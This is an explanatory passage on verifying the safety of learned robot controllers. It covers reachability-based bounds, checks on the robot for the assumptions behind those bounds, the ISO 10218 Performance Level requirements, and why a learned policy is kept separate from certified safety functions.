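A guarantee can cover states that no test run reaches. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) fit a network to safe recordings, then divide the robot's possible states into cells. For each cell, they compute a region that contains every state the robot could reach from it. During retraining, they penalise overlap between these regions and the states in which the robot touches an obstacle. The remaining overlap is an upper bound on safety violations over the whole workspace.

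The bound requires known equations of motion and obstacles that don't move. Only measurements on the robot can show whether such assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Check on the robot |
|---|---|
| The equations of motion are accurate enough | Brake and turn at full speed with the heaviest load, and compare the motion with the prediction |
| The state estimate is accurate enough | Compare it with an independent measurement, especially close to obstacles |
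| The controller acts on time | Log the longest delay between a sensor reading and the motor's response |
| A safe action always exists | Count the steps at which the solver fails or a motor reaches its limit |
| The robot starts inside the guaranteed set | Calculate the margin, and any functions derived from it, before each run |
| The model contains every obstacle | Place objects that the sensors may miss, such as glass or thin cables |

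If a measured error is larger than the proof allows, the engineer has to redo the calculation with the larger value. Logging the barrier condition is also useful because it can reveal a problem long before a collision does. If the condition fails at some step while the filter is running, one of the assumptions is wrong, even if the robot hits nothing.

### What ISO 10218 asks of safety functions

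ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of the new edition sets requirements for the robot itself (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool and the task (ISO, 2025). Part 2 excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can access, and the hazards of a mobile base, so it applies to a factory arm but not to a self-driving car.

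The standard assigns requirements to safety functions, such as stopping the robot when a person opens a gate. Each function has a required reliability, expressed as a Performance Level (PL) from a to e or as a Safety Integrity Level (SIL). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, gives these defaults from Part 2:

| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
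|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions controlled by the protective devices stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The full list is in an annex that IBF Solutions calls informative, but ISO's contents page marks it as normative, which means binding. According to *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023) by KAN, a German occupational-safety commission, the final draft required a robot under Part 1 to meet the listed levels. For an installation under Part 2, the engineer could use the listed level or derive another from a risk assessment with prescribed parameters.

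Imitation error does not appear among these requirements, and a few hundred failure-free runs don't establish a Performance Level. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with a robot-control manufacturer about the draft, listed SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours, as one of the accepted options. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take 6.8 million hours without a failure, while three hundred one-minute runs add up to five hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component reliability and how the safety circuit detects faults, but no comparable calculation exists for a learned policy's decisions.

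The policy should therefore be kept out of the safety functions. It proposes movements, and a separate safety controller with certified sensors limits the speed and stops the robot if a person comes too close. A safety filter like those tested on π0.5 doesn't replace that controller, because its camera, object detector and computer would all have to meet the required Performance Level. The filter can still reduce how often the certified controller has to stop the robot, and the engineer should also report how often those stops occur. KAN adds that the draft did not support the use of self-developing AI in safety functions. A network with frozen weights may not count as self-developing, but it would still have to meet the Performance Level.

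*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) lists both parts as harmonised standards in the European Union, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements they cover. The listing ends on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Anyone selling a robot after that date should check whether the Commission has listed the standard again under the new law.
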